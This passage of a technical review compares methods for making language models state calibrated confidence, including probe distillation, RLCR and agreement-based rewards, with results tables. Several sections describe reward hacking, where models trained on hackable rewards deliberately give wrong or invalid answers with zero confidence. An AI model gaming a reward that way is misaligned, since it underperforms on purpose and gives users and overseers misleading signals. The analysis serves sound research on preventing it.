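The student is at least as well calibrated as its teacher but has a worse Brier score, which suggests that it separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Platt scaling on token probability gives a lower ECE and a similar Brier score, so a developer with labels could get much the same result by fitting a two-parameter curve. To show how well agreement substitutes for labels, the comparison would need to include the same linear predictor fitted to right/wrong labels.

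With only five samples per training question, the student's ECE was still less than half that of the best label-free, single-response baseline. Reading the response with a different model, Gemma 3 4B, gave almost the same results as using the answering model's own hidden states. The method therefore also works for models that return only text, and much of the information the student uses must be in the question and response. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the student on one question-answering dataset and tested it on another, its ECE was 0.134, against 0.283 for token probability. BaseCal's approach of taking confidence scores from a paired base model failed on all the Qwen3 reasoning models they tried.

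Better calibration sometimes came with lower accuracy. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini answered science questions after seeing a smaller Qwen3 student model's answer and the student's confidence in it. Averaged over five Qwen3 students, this lowered GPT-4o-mini's ECE from 0.27 to 0.13. But with the smallest student, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 69% to 63%.

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a small predictor to estimate, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed by meaning. The predictor can then score a particular answer as well as the overall spread. It performed about as well as the sampling method it was trained to imitate, but it did not clearly beat specialized probes on any single task.

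### Training the model to state its agreement

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on agreement among ten samples. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.999, the trained model's stated confidence 0.774, and the entropy of the token probabilities from one pass 0.701. The paper reports that the trained model recovered 77.5% of the available discrimination, but that figure is the ratio of 0.774 to 0.999. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the model recovered 55%.

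The result also calls for caution because agreement reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this test but usually has one of around 0.8 on factual questions, so the test was probably unusually favourable to it. The successful version was a change made after a pre-registered experiment had failed. Training also lowered accuracy, so the model may have moved toward answers whose correctness is easier to predict. But the drop in accuracy alone is unlikely to have produced the result, because a control model trained on shuffled confidence targets had an AUROC of 0.501.

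### Training the model to state a probe's score

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses a probe as the teacher instead. The procedure, called Probe-SD, has five steps:

1. Fit a linear probe to about 10,000 graded answers to TriviaQA questions. It reads the hidden state after the chain of thought, just before the final answer.
2. Have the reasoning model answer 15,000 training questions 20 times each, with a confidence from 1 to 100.
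3. Score each response with the probe and overwrite the stated confidence with that score, including any mention of it in the chain of thought.
4. Use another language model to discard responses whose wording no longer fits the number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35, and keep one response per question.
5. Fine-tune the base model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

In one training example, the model named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe scored the model's answer at 0.665, so the training data keeps York as the answer but changes the confidence to 66. The procedure changes the confidence the model learns to state, without correcting its answers.

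A variant, Probe-SD-Q, gives each response the average probe score of all 20 responses to the question. Two controls keep the same pipeline but replace the probe score. One uses sample agreement, and the other uses measured accuracy, the share of the 20 responses that were right. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. The out-of-domain figures are averages over Natural Questions, SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions about named people, places and things.

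| Method | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | Out-of-domain: ECE | Out-of-domain: AUROC | Out-of-domain: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Isotonic rescaling | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Student of sample agreement | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| Student of measured accuracy | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
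| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| The probe itself | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.795 | 0.126 |

On TriviaQA, isotonic rescaling is as well calibrated as the best student. But the model's accuracy drops from 73% on TriviaQA to an average of 26% on the other datasets, and an isotonic curve fitted to TriviaQA can't adjust to the drop. The probe-trained students are much better calibrated on those datasets, and they also rank answers better. On a second model, Ministral 3 8B, out-of-domain ECE fell from 0.634 to 0.169 with the student trained on sample agreement, 0.140 with Probe-SD, and 0.089 with Probe-SD-Q.

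The frozen probe is still better calibrated than its Qwen student on new datasets, so a developer who can read hidden states in the finished system has little reason to distil the probe for factual questions like these. Distillation also has only a small advantage over training directly on grades. ConfTuner, trained on graded answers to the probe's training questions, had a slightly worse out-of-domain ECE than the distilled student but a better AUROC and Brier score, although this was a single run. ConfTuner's weakness is that it trains only the final confidence number. When responses also mentioned a confidence in the chain of thought, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

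Probe-SD also raised accuracy by about two points, to 74.9% on TriviaQA and 27.9% out-of-domain. The same gain appeared when the researchers left the original confidences in the training data, so it comes from starting with the base model. A majority vote over 32 samples from the original model reduced false answers more than distillation did, reaching 77.1% accuracy on TriviaQA without training.

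### Why the more accurate label trained the worse student

The model trained to predict measured accuracy had twice the out-of-domain ECE of the model trained to predict the average probe score, even though its training targets were much closer to the true accuracy. On held-out samples of the training questions, a ten-sample estimate of accuracy had a typical error of 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the average probe score.

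Two hybrid students were trained to test whether the improvement came from the order of the labels or from their values. The first learned labels that ranked the training responses by measured accuracy but used the probe's set of values. Its out-of-domain ECE was 0.233, no better than before. The second learned labels that combined the probe's ranking with the values of measured accuracy, and its ECE was 0.145. The ranking therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Questions that the models practically never answered correctly accounted for 92% of the gain in Brier score. On those questions, the average stated confidence was 0.29 for the student trained on measured accuracy and 0.18 for the student trained on the probe's ranking.

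The researchers' explanation is that probe scores are easier to learn than measured accuracy. The probe computes its score from the model's hidden state, so a student with similar internal representations can learn the same pattern. Measured accuracy also reflects differences between questions that the hidden state does not encode. A student can memorize these differences for the training questions, but that doesn't help on new ones. Consistent with this, the student trained on probe scores reproduced its training labels more closely than the student trained on measured accuracy (correlations of 0.92 and 0.86). The researchers say this result supports the explanation without proving it, and they tested it only on Qwen.

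The training loss may add to the problem. A student trained with squared error learns to predict the average label for questions it can't tell apart. This pipeline instead trains the student to write its confidence as text, so an ideal student samples a number from the full distribution of labels. Suppose the student can't distinguish between two equally large sets of questions, one with labels near 100 and the other with labels near 1. With squared error, it would predict about 50 for every question, which is calibrated. Trained on text, it would write about 100 half the time, and only half of those answers would be right. ConfTuner's loss avoids this because it penalizes splitting probability between distant numbers.

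There is some evidence of this scatter. When the researchers repeated the experiment on MMLU, the confidence of the student trained on measured accuracy varied more than twice as much between samples of the same prompt as Probe-SD's did (standard deviations of 0.198 and 0.088). But scatter can't explain most of the out-of-domain result. There, that student's average confidence was about 18 points above its accuracy, compared with 11 for Probe-SD, and averaging repeated statements of confidence would not remove this overconfidence.

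If unpredictable variation is the cause, measured accuracy should become a better label as the number of training questions grows, at least with a squared-error loss. EliCal used similar labels, a squared-error loss and far more questions, and it worked well. The result with 10,000 questions therefore supports trying probe labels when training data is limited, but it doesn't show that measured accuracy is a worse label in general.

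### The missing comparison with sampling

The main results of *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* leave out the most obvious baseline, which is to sample the original model several times and use the agreement as the confidence score. The appendices compare agreement with the probe, but only on picking out right answers among samples for the same question. The two are about equally good at this, with AUROCs of 0.637 for agreement and 0.650 for the probe on Qwen, and 0.669 and 0.637 on Ministral. These results are little evidence of how well either method separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't.

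They also found that on the 58% of TriviaQA questions where agreement and the probe's score were close, agreement was only about one point too high. On the 13% where the probe's score was far higher, agreement averaged 0.39 although 77% of the answers were right. If all the right answers to each question had been grouped together, average agreement would have been at least 0.77² ≈ 0.59. The grouping must therefore have split right answers, either because their wording differed or because a question had several correct answers. Better grouping might have improved both agreement and the student trained on it.

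The student did not copy this error, although the paper's main text describes it as inherited. On the same questions, the student's confidence was only four points above its accuracy. Distillation can smooth out an error like this because nothing in the student's input predicted which right answers the grouping would split.

The researchers had ten samples for every test question, but no appendix reports the overall ECE, AUROC or Brier score of agreement at test time. It is therefore unclear whether Probe-SD gives better confidence estimates than ten samples or only produces them with less compute. Sampling could plausibly be better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. On SimpleQA Verified, Wu and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.792 for self-consistency across 16 other models, while Probe-SD reached 0.671 with Qwen3-14B. Differences between the models could explain that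 gap, so both methods would need to be tested on the same model.

### Consistent errors and the limits of self-consistency

Neither the probe nor its student reliably detects consistent errors. In the MMLU experiment, the researchers asked each question with the answer options in four orders. The table shows Qwen3-14B's average confidence, grouped by whether its most common answer changed with the order.

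| Source | Same right answer in every order | Answer depends on order | Same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Probe-SD | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The probe and the student assign less confidence to consistent errors than to consistent right answers. But they still assign about 0.7 on the questions with consistent errors, where roughly 5% of the answers are right. That is higher than their confidence on the order-dependent questions, where more than 40% are right. The probe has this weakness even though it was trained on right/wrong labels, so a lack of labels is not the only cause.

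This matters for a broader proposal. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency, by which they mean that a model's outputs on related inputs should fit together. A model's answer should not change with the user's stated opinion, for example, and its descriptions of its own behaviour should match that behaviour. They treat calibration as one such self-description. If a model states probability q of answering a question correctly, and aᵢ is 1 when sampled answer i is right and 0 otherwise, the objective is

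score(q, (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ)

where score is a proper scoring rule. As Pres and colleagues point out, the model can't compute aᵢ itself, so calibration requires an outside source of truth. Replacing aᵢ with agreement removes that requirement, but then the model learns only to describe how often it repeats itself.

They also warn that a model can satisfy a consistency objective in useless ways, such as being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining the objective with ordinary training or limiting how far the model can drift. With agreement as the target, a model could score perfectly by giving one fixed answer to each question with 100% confidence, however often it was wrong. The students in these experiments cannot lower their loss that way, because their labels come from the original model and stay fixed. If a developer instead kept recomputing agreement from the model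 in training, the model could.

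## Reinforcement learning with a reward for calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces new answers throughout training and learns from a reward for each one, whereas in distillation it learns from fixed labels. In a common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes a group of responses to each question, a program scores them, and the update makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward can depend on both the answer and the stated confidence, so one training run can target both.

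### How a reward for correctness alone affects confidence

RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states, so the model loses nothing by stating 100% every time. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA and then asked it for its confidence. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. ECE fell because the model made fewer errors, not because its confidence was better calibrated. It stated nearly 100% for almost everything, so its ECE matched its share of wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance, but the base model's was only 0.54, so there was little useful information in the stated confidence for RLVR to remove. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

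A correctness reward can also distort token probabilities. Suppose a model must reply "Yes" or "No", and "Yes" is right in 70% of similar cases. If the model says "Yes" with probability s, its expected reward is 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1. The expected cross-entropy loss used in supervised fine-tuning is instead lowest at s = 0.7. Reinforcement learning with this reward therefore pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1 even when it works as intended.

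*Know When You're Wrong* makes a similar argument and tests it on Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained the model further on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO (direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse responses). They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, with a version of P(True). These are averages over seven tasks:

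| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The researchers conclude in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but in these figures the only decline is in DPO's AUROC. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair an overconfident model and that more GRPO does not, but it doesn't show that GRPO caused the overconfidence. The starting model's probabilities were extreme, as predicted, with only about 6% of its confidences on TriviaQA between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 82% after supervised fine-tuning.

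RLVR affects agreement between samples less. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, measured semantic entropy in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after RLVR. ECE and AUROC, averaged over four datasets, changed by no more than 0.02 for any model. A reasoning model's hidden states can also retain usable information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, as the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* showed. A better reward might teach the model to use that information.

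### Why the squared error needs a correctness reward

Damani and colleagues propose RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, discusses what could be wrong with it and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

At q = 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At q = 0.1, they earn 0.19 and −0.01. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

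E[R] = p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

With the squared error alone, the expected reward is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is correct and q is the stated confidence. Honest confidence (q = p) earns −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, therefore scores as well as a certainly correct answer given with full confidence, and better than an honest attempt at any question the model is unsure about. The model can get the highest possible reward by answering every question with nonsense and stating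 0% confidence.

RLCR removes this incentive, but only barely when confidence is low. At the same confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so being right hardly affects the reward when q is near zero. If training raises a model's chance on a hard question from 5% to 10%, and the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward rises by 0.0075 under RLCR, compared with 0.05 under RLVR. RLCR may therefore be slower to teach a model to answer questions that it almost always gets wrong.

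### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They call a reward hackable if a model can gain by deliberately answering wrongly with low confidence. A non-hackable reward has to make honest confidence the best choice, and the honest reward must not fall as the chance of being right rises. Their conditions amount to requiring a function w(c) ≥ 0 such that

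f′(c) = (1 − c)w(c), g′(c) = −c·w(c), and f(0) ≥ g(0)

The slope conditions make honest confidence optimal. The honest reward then changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), a gap that never shrinks as p rises, so it's enough to check the gap at zero. In other words, a right answer with no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer with no confidence. RLCR meets this condition exactly, with 0 for both. Several similar rewards fail it:

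| Reward | Right answer at zero confidence | Honest expected reward | Deliberate errors pay if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0 | p² | Never |
| Correctness with double squared error | −1 | p(2p − 1) | 0.5 |
| Correctness with log score | Minus infinity | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | About 0.65 |
| Squared error alone | −1 | −p(1 − p) | 1 |

A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under all four.

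Non-hackable rewards can also be understood in terms of exams. Kalai and colleagues describe a test where a right answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so a test-taker should answer only if their chance of being right exceeds t. Tan and colleagues show that every reward satisfying their conditions is a weighted average of the scores on such tests over different values of t, plus fixed offsets. RLCR corresponds to weights of 2(1 − t), so tests with milder penalties count more.

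They then tested whether models exploit hackable rewards in practice. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B after training with different rewards. The modified HotpotQA leaves out some of the paragraphs supplied with each question, so the model sometimes lacks the evidence it needs. DeepMath is a set of math problems.

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA: easy | Medium | Hard | HotpotQA | DeepMath: easy |
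|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% | 51.1% |
| Correctness with double squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% | 0.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled squared error, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA fell by a relative 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This fits the theory, since the model is more likely to be below the 50% threshold on hard questions. Average accuracy alone could hide this behaviour, because a model that gives up on its hardest questions may still do well on the rest.

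But the theory doesn't predict when a model will learn to exploit the reward during training. The same reward did no visible harm on ordinary HotpotQA, or on hard problems from another mathematics set, BigMath, where accuracy was only about 32%. Damani and colleagues saw the same inconsistency with the log score. When a model had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence every time. On HotpotQA, however, a model trained with the log score still answered 59.5% of questions correctly. A developer could therefore test a hackable reward on one dataset without seeing the problem, then encounter it on another. A non-hackable reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. A model trained with one that Tan and colleagues designed to heavily penalize overconfidence solved only 33.1% of the easy DeepMath problems.

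That reward was one of a series that penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence differently. RLCR penalizes both equally, since its expected loss from misstating confidence is (q − p)². In most tests of the series, the rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily produced less overconfident models. This could be useful where a confident error does more harm than an unnecessary check.

The exploit also affects two earlier methods. SaySelf (Xu and colleagues, 2024) rewards only a low squared error, and Rewarding Doubt (Bani-Harouni, Stangel and colleagues) uses a log score, clipped to keep the penalty finite. Neither includes a reward for correctness. When Damani and colleagues applied the squared-error reward to the whole response of their RLVR model, accuracy fell to zero. When they updated only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC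 was just 0.53. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Rewarding Doubt left Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions almost unchanged, but Mistral 7B's fell from 41.9% to 19.3%, partly because the model declined to answer 27.6% of the questions.

### What RLCR gains

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of context. They had removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence. They compared RLCR with several ways of getting a confidence estimate from the RLVR model, including a classifier made by fine-tuning a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B on right/wrong labels. The out-of-domain columns show averages over six datasets of trivia, science, common-sense and mathematics questions.

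| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Out-of-domain: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
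| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 with no clear loss of accuracy. It separated right from wrong answers roughly as well as the average probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC of 0.69 for RLCR and 0.72 for the token probability, each with a margin of error of about 0.04). The token probability's main fault is its scale, which Platt scaling or isotonic regression could correct, but the comparison doesn't include a rescaled version. The result therefore shows that RLCR teaches good calibration on the training task, but not that reinforcement learning was necessary.

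With RLCR's accuracy on the six out-of-domain datasets, always stating 50% confidence would give an average ECE of 0.23, slightly better than the classifier and almost as good as RLCR. RLCR has an ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it gets 12% right, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it gets 91% right. The error must be mostly overconfidence on SimpleQA and mostly underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, so the model's confidence changes much less than its accuracy between the two. Much of the improvement in average ECE from 0.46 to 0.21 comes from no longer stating 100% confidence everywhere.

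RLCR's AUROC of 0.68 is the stronger out-of-domain evidence, since no other method in the comparison exceeded 0.60. Its Brier score of 0.21 is also better than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50% confidence. Its higher out-of-domain accuracy comes almost entirely from the two mathematics datasets.

The linear probe is probably a weak baseline here. It reads the last layer, whereas the probes in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* worked best about 60% to 65% of the way through the network, and those near the output transferred less well. The tasks differ, but a probe on a middle layer would have been a fairer test of whether a frozen model is enough.

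RLCR had no advantage over the classifier when the researchers trained on mathematics. Both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics problems, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67. RLCR matched the classifier after supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, but its accuracy on other tasks was then 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning. Much of this drop came from the model putting arbitrary numbers in the answer field of non-mathematical questions. Adding a warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

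RLCR also improved calibration in other models. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.09 with RLCR versus 0.38 with RLVR for Olmo 2 7B, and 0.23 versus 0.36 for Qwen3-8B. AUROC with RLCR was only 0.58 for both models.

The reward matters much more than the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 and used fewer than half as many tokens. RLCR's confidence can also improve the choice of answer. Averaged over seven datasets, a vote weighted by stated confidence was more accurate than a plain majority vote.

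Damani and colleagues sample repeated answers to improve accuracy, and they average repeated confidence statements for a single answer. They don't test agreement between samples as a confidence score in the main results or the appendices. That is the most widely used training-free method, so their experiments don't establish whether RLCR beats it.

### RLCR against sample agreement

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, include that comparison. They also propose their own method, C3RL, in which the model states a confidence from 1 to 10. Its reward has three parts:

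- 1 for a right answer
- plus 0.1 if the confidence is on the correct side of the midpoint (above 5 for a right answer, 5 or below for a wrong one), or minus 0.1 if it is not
- plus 0.5 for a right answer to a question that the original model got wrong in all ten samples, or minus 0.5 for a wrong answer to one that it got right in all ten

The training set contained 106,000 mathematics, science and logic questions. The table averages results on held-out questions from the same sources and on two sets of exam questions, AGIEval and MMLU. Agreement is measured over ten samples from the untrained model, and the accuracy listed for this method is that of the majority vote. The supervised method trains the model to state its accuracy over ten samples.

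| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated confidence | 54.9% | 0.554 | 0.337 | 43.9% | 0.569 | 0.276 |
| Untrained, sample agreement | 59.2% | 0.744 | 0.146 | 43.1% | 0.721 | 0.200 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.1% | 0.726 | 0.100 | 40.8% | 0.598 | 0.190 |
| RLVR | 65.3% | 0.550 | 0.300 | 48.9% | 0.549 | 0.380 |
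| Squared error alone | 56.6% | 0.761 | 0.117 | 23.3% | 0.667 | 0.081 |
| RLCR | 64.4% | 0.674 | 0.163 | 46.7% | 0.709 | 0.112 |
| C3RL | 64.5% | 0.696 | 0.107 | 50.1% | 0.691 | 0.159 |

On Qwen, sample agreement has a better AUROC and ECE than RLCR. C3RL has a better ECE than agreement but a worse AUROC. On Llama, agreement has a slightly better AUROC than RLCR but a much worse ECE. Results on three benchmarks with images, run only on Qwen, followed the same pattern as that model's text results.

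Agreement's lead in AUROC comes mainly from questions unlike the training data. On MMLU, agreement scored 0.759 and RLCR 0.607 with Qwen, while with Llama agreement scored 0.733 and RLCR 0.670. The two methods were close on the held-out questions, where agreement scored 0.762 and RLCR 0.751 with Qwen, and agreement scored 0.787 and RLCR 0.799 with Llama. After training, a single answer can thus predict its own correctness about as well as ten samples from the original model, but this ability transfers less well to new exams.

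Training has a clearer advantage over sampling in accuracy. RLCR's single answers on Qwen were 5.2 points more accurate than the majority vote. The lead was 11.2 points on the held-out questions, 3.8 on AGIEval and 0.8 on MMLU. RLVR was more accurate still, so the gain comes from rewarding correctness, not from the confidence term. Adding the confidence term to RLVR lowered accuracy by about one point for Qwen and about two for Llama, which is the relevant comparison for developers who already plan to use RLVR.

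AUROC and ECE alone are not enough to judge these methods. The squared-error reward cut Llama's accuracy from 43.9% to 23.3% but gave it the lowest ECE in the table, and it had the highest AUROC on Qwen. A model that learns to give wrong answers to hard questions and state low confidence in them will look well calibrated, and its errors will be easy to detect.

C3RL's reward doesn't explain its good ECE on Qwen. Confidences of 6 and 10 always get the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the model to distinguish a 60% chance of being correct from a 100% chance. Yang and colleagues argue that RLCR pushes confidence to the extremes of 1 and 10, while C3RL gives more varied values. The extremes may be a result of their particular training run, because RLCR's reward favours intermediate values whenever the true chance is intermediate, and Damani and colleagues' own RLCR model used the whole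 range.

The study omits two tests that would help explain these results. The first is sample agreement adjusted with a curve fitted to right/wrong labels. The reinforcement learning methods used an answer key for 106,000 questions, while agreement used none, and a few hundred labels might have lowered its ECE without affecting its AUROC. The second is agreement among samples from a trained model, such as the RLVR model, which could combine the accuracy gained from training with sampling's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Without this second test, the comparison can't separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of trained confidence.

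### Rewarding agreement instead of stated confidence

Yu and colleagues' experiments come close to supplying both missing tests. Their method, CSR (calibration with semantic reward), doesn't train the model to state a confidence at all. It trains the model so that agreement between its samples becomes a better sign of correctness. If a is the share of the other responses in the group that agree with a given response, the reward for that response is

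R = y + λ[y·a + (1 − y)(1 − a)]

CSR gives right answers a higher reward when they agree with each other, and wrong answers a higher reward when they differ. It therefore penalizes consistent errors, at least on training questions where the model sometimes answers differently. RLVR gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the wrong answers match, so it doesn't specifically discourage consistent errors.

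This reward can also favour wrong answers. Without the correctness term, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples, because scattered wrong answers earn the full agreement reward. Even with that term, a wrong answer can earn more than a right one. The researchers increased λ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, and at 1.2, an answer that no other response shares earns 1.2 if it is wrong but only 1 if it is right. The model might therefore learn less from rare successes on hard questions. That would fit the result for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 27.0% with CSR and 30.8% with RLVR, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

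The researchers trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA and three other question-answering datasets without supporting documents. The table shows averages over the four datasets. The fitted classifier is a random forest trained on labels to predict correctness from the similarity of 16 samples.

| Confidence | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | ECE | Qwen2.5 7B: AUROC | ECE | Mistral 7B: AUROC | ECE |
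|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, semantic entropy | 0.747 | 0.173 | 0.788 | 0.259 | 0.743 | 0.201 |
| RLVR, semantic entropy | 0.767 | 0.186 | 0.782 | 0.258 | 0.748 | 0.206 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.163 | 0.703 | 0.199 | 0.675 | 0.184 |
| CSR, semantic entropy | 0.834 | 0.108 | 0.868 | 0.111 | 0.805 | 0.130 |
| Untrained, fitted classifier | 0.750 | 0.029 | 0.699 | 0.115 | 0.656 | 0.039 |
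| CSR, fitted classifier | 0.792 | 0.031 | 0.816 | 0.061 | 0.713 | 0.028 |

Semantic entropy from the untrained models has a higher AUROC than RLCR's stated confidence in all three cases, but the scoring favours semantic entropy. For the sampling methods, a question counts as correctly answered only if at least half of the 16 samples are right. Widely scattered samples therefore have high semantic entropy and also count as wrong almost by definition. For RLCR, the researchers scored a single answer. Comparisons between the sampling methods, which share a scoring rule, are more reliable.

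RLVR alone did little to improve semantic entropy, whereas CSR raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 over the untrained models. With a classifier fitted to labels, the untrained Llama and Mistral models had an ECE below 0.04, much lower than CSR achieved without one. The untrained Qwen model with a classifier had about the same ECE as CSR. A fitted classifier can therefore replace CSR if the only aim is a low ECE, but CSR is still better at discrimination, with an AUROC 0.04 to 0.12 higher when both use the same kind of classifier.

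A system that answers only when it is confident needs both accuracy and discrimination. Yu and colleagues measured the two together by ranking questions by confidence and averaging the accuracy of the retained questions over all levels of coverage. On Llama, this average was 0.569 for the untrained model, 0.622 after RLVR and 0.636 after CSR, so most of the gain came from rewarding correctness. On Qwen, it was 0.499, 0.507 and 0.555, so most of the gain came from rewarding agreement. CSR still requires several samples per question, but it may need fewer. On HotpotQA with Llama, CSR had an AUROC of about 0.90 with eight samples, while the untrained model reached 0.74 with 32.

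## Reducing false answers without training

Developers can reduce false answers without changing a model's weights by making better use of what the model already produces. For example, they can choose among several sampled answers, have the model decline some questions, or change how it turns its internal states into text. They can also give the model information it lacks, usually by supplying documents. The difference matters most when a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is asked, because methods that rely only on the model can at best suppress that answer, and correcting it takes outside information.

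### Majority vote

A majority vote removes errors that vary between samples. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K in which a woman sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. A single response added 48 and 24 and got 62, but five samples gave 72, 72, 62, 72 and 72, so the vote returned the right total. A vote can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. On a problem about 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour, a single response correctly gave $10, but five samples gave 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10, so the vote returned $12.

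In a vote over sampled answers, the right answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if it gets less than half. Suppose it has a probability of 0.4. If six wrong answers have a probability of 0.1 each, a vote over many samples is almost always right. If a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.6, accuracy falls from 40% with one sample to 32% with five and 15% with 25. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the number of samples makes no difference. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* describes two GPQA questions where the listed answer was B and every run of the test returned C.

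Voting began with much weaker models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the best-known early result, in which 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Mehta tested four newer models on 100 GSM8K problems:

| Model | One sample | Vote over 5 | Vote over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
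| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

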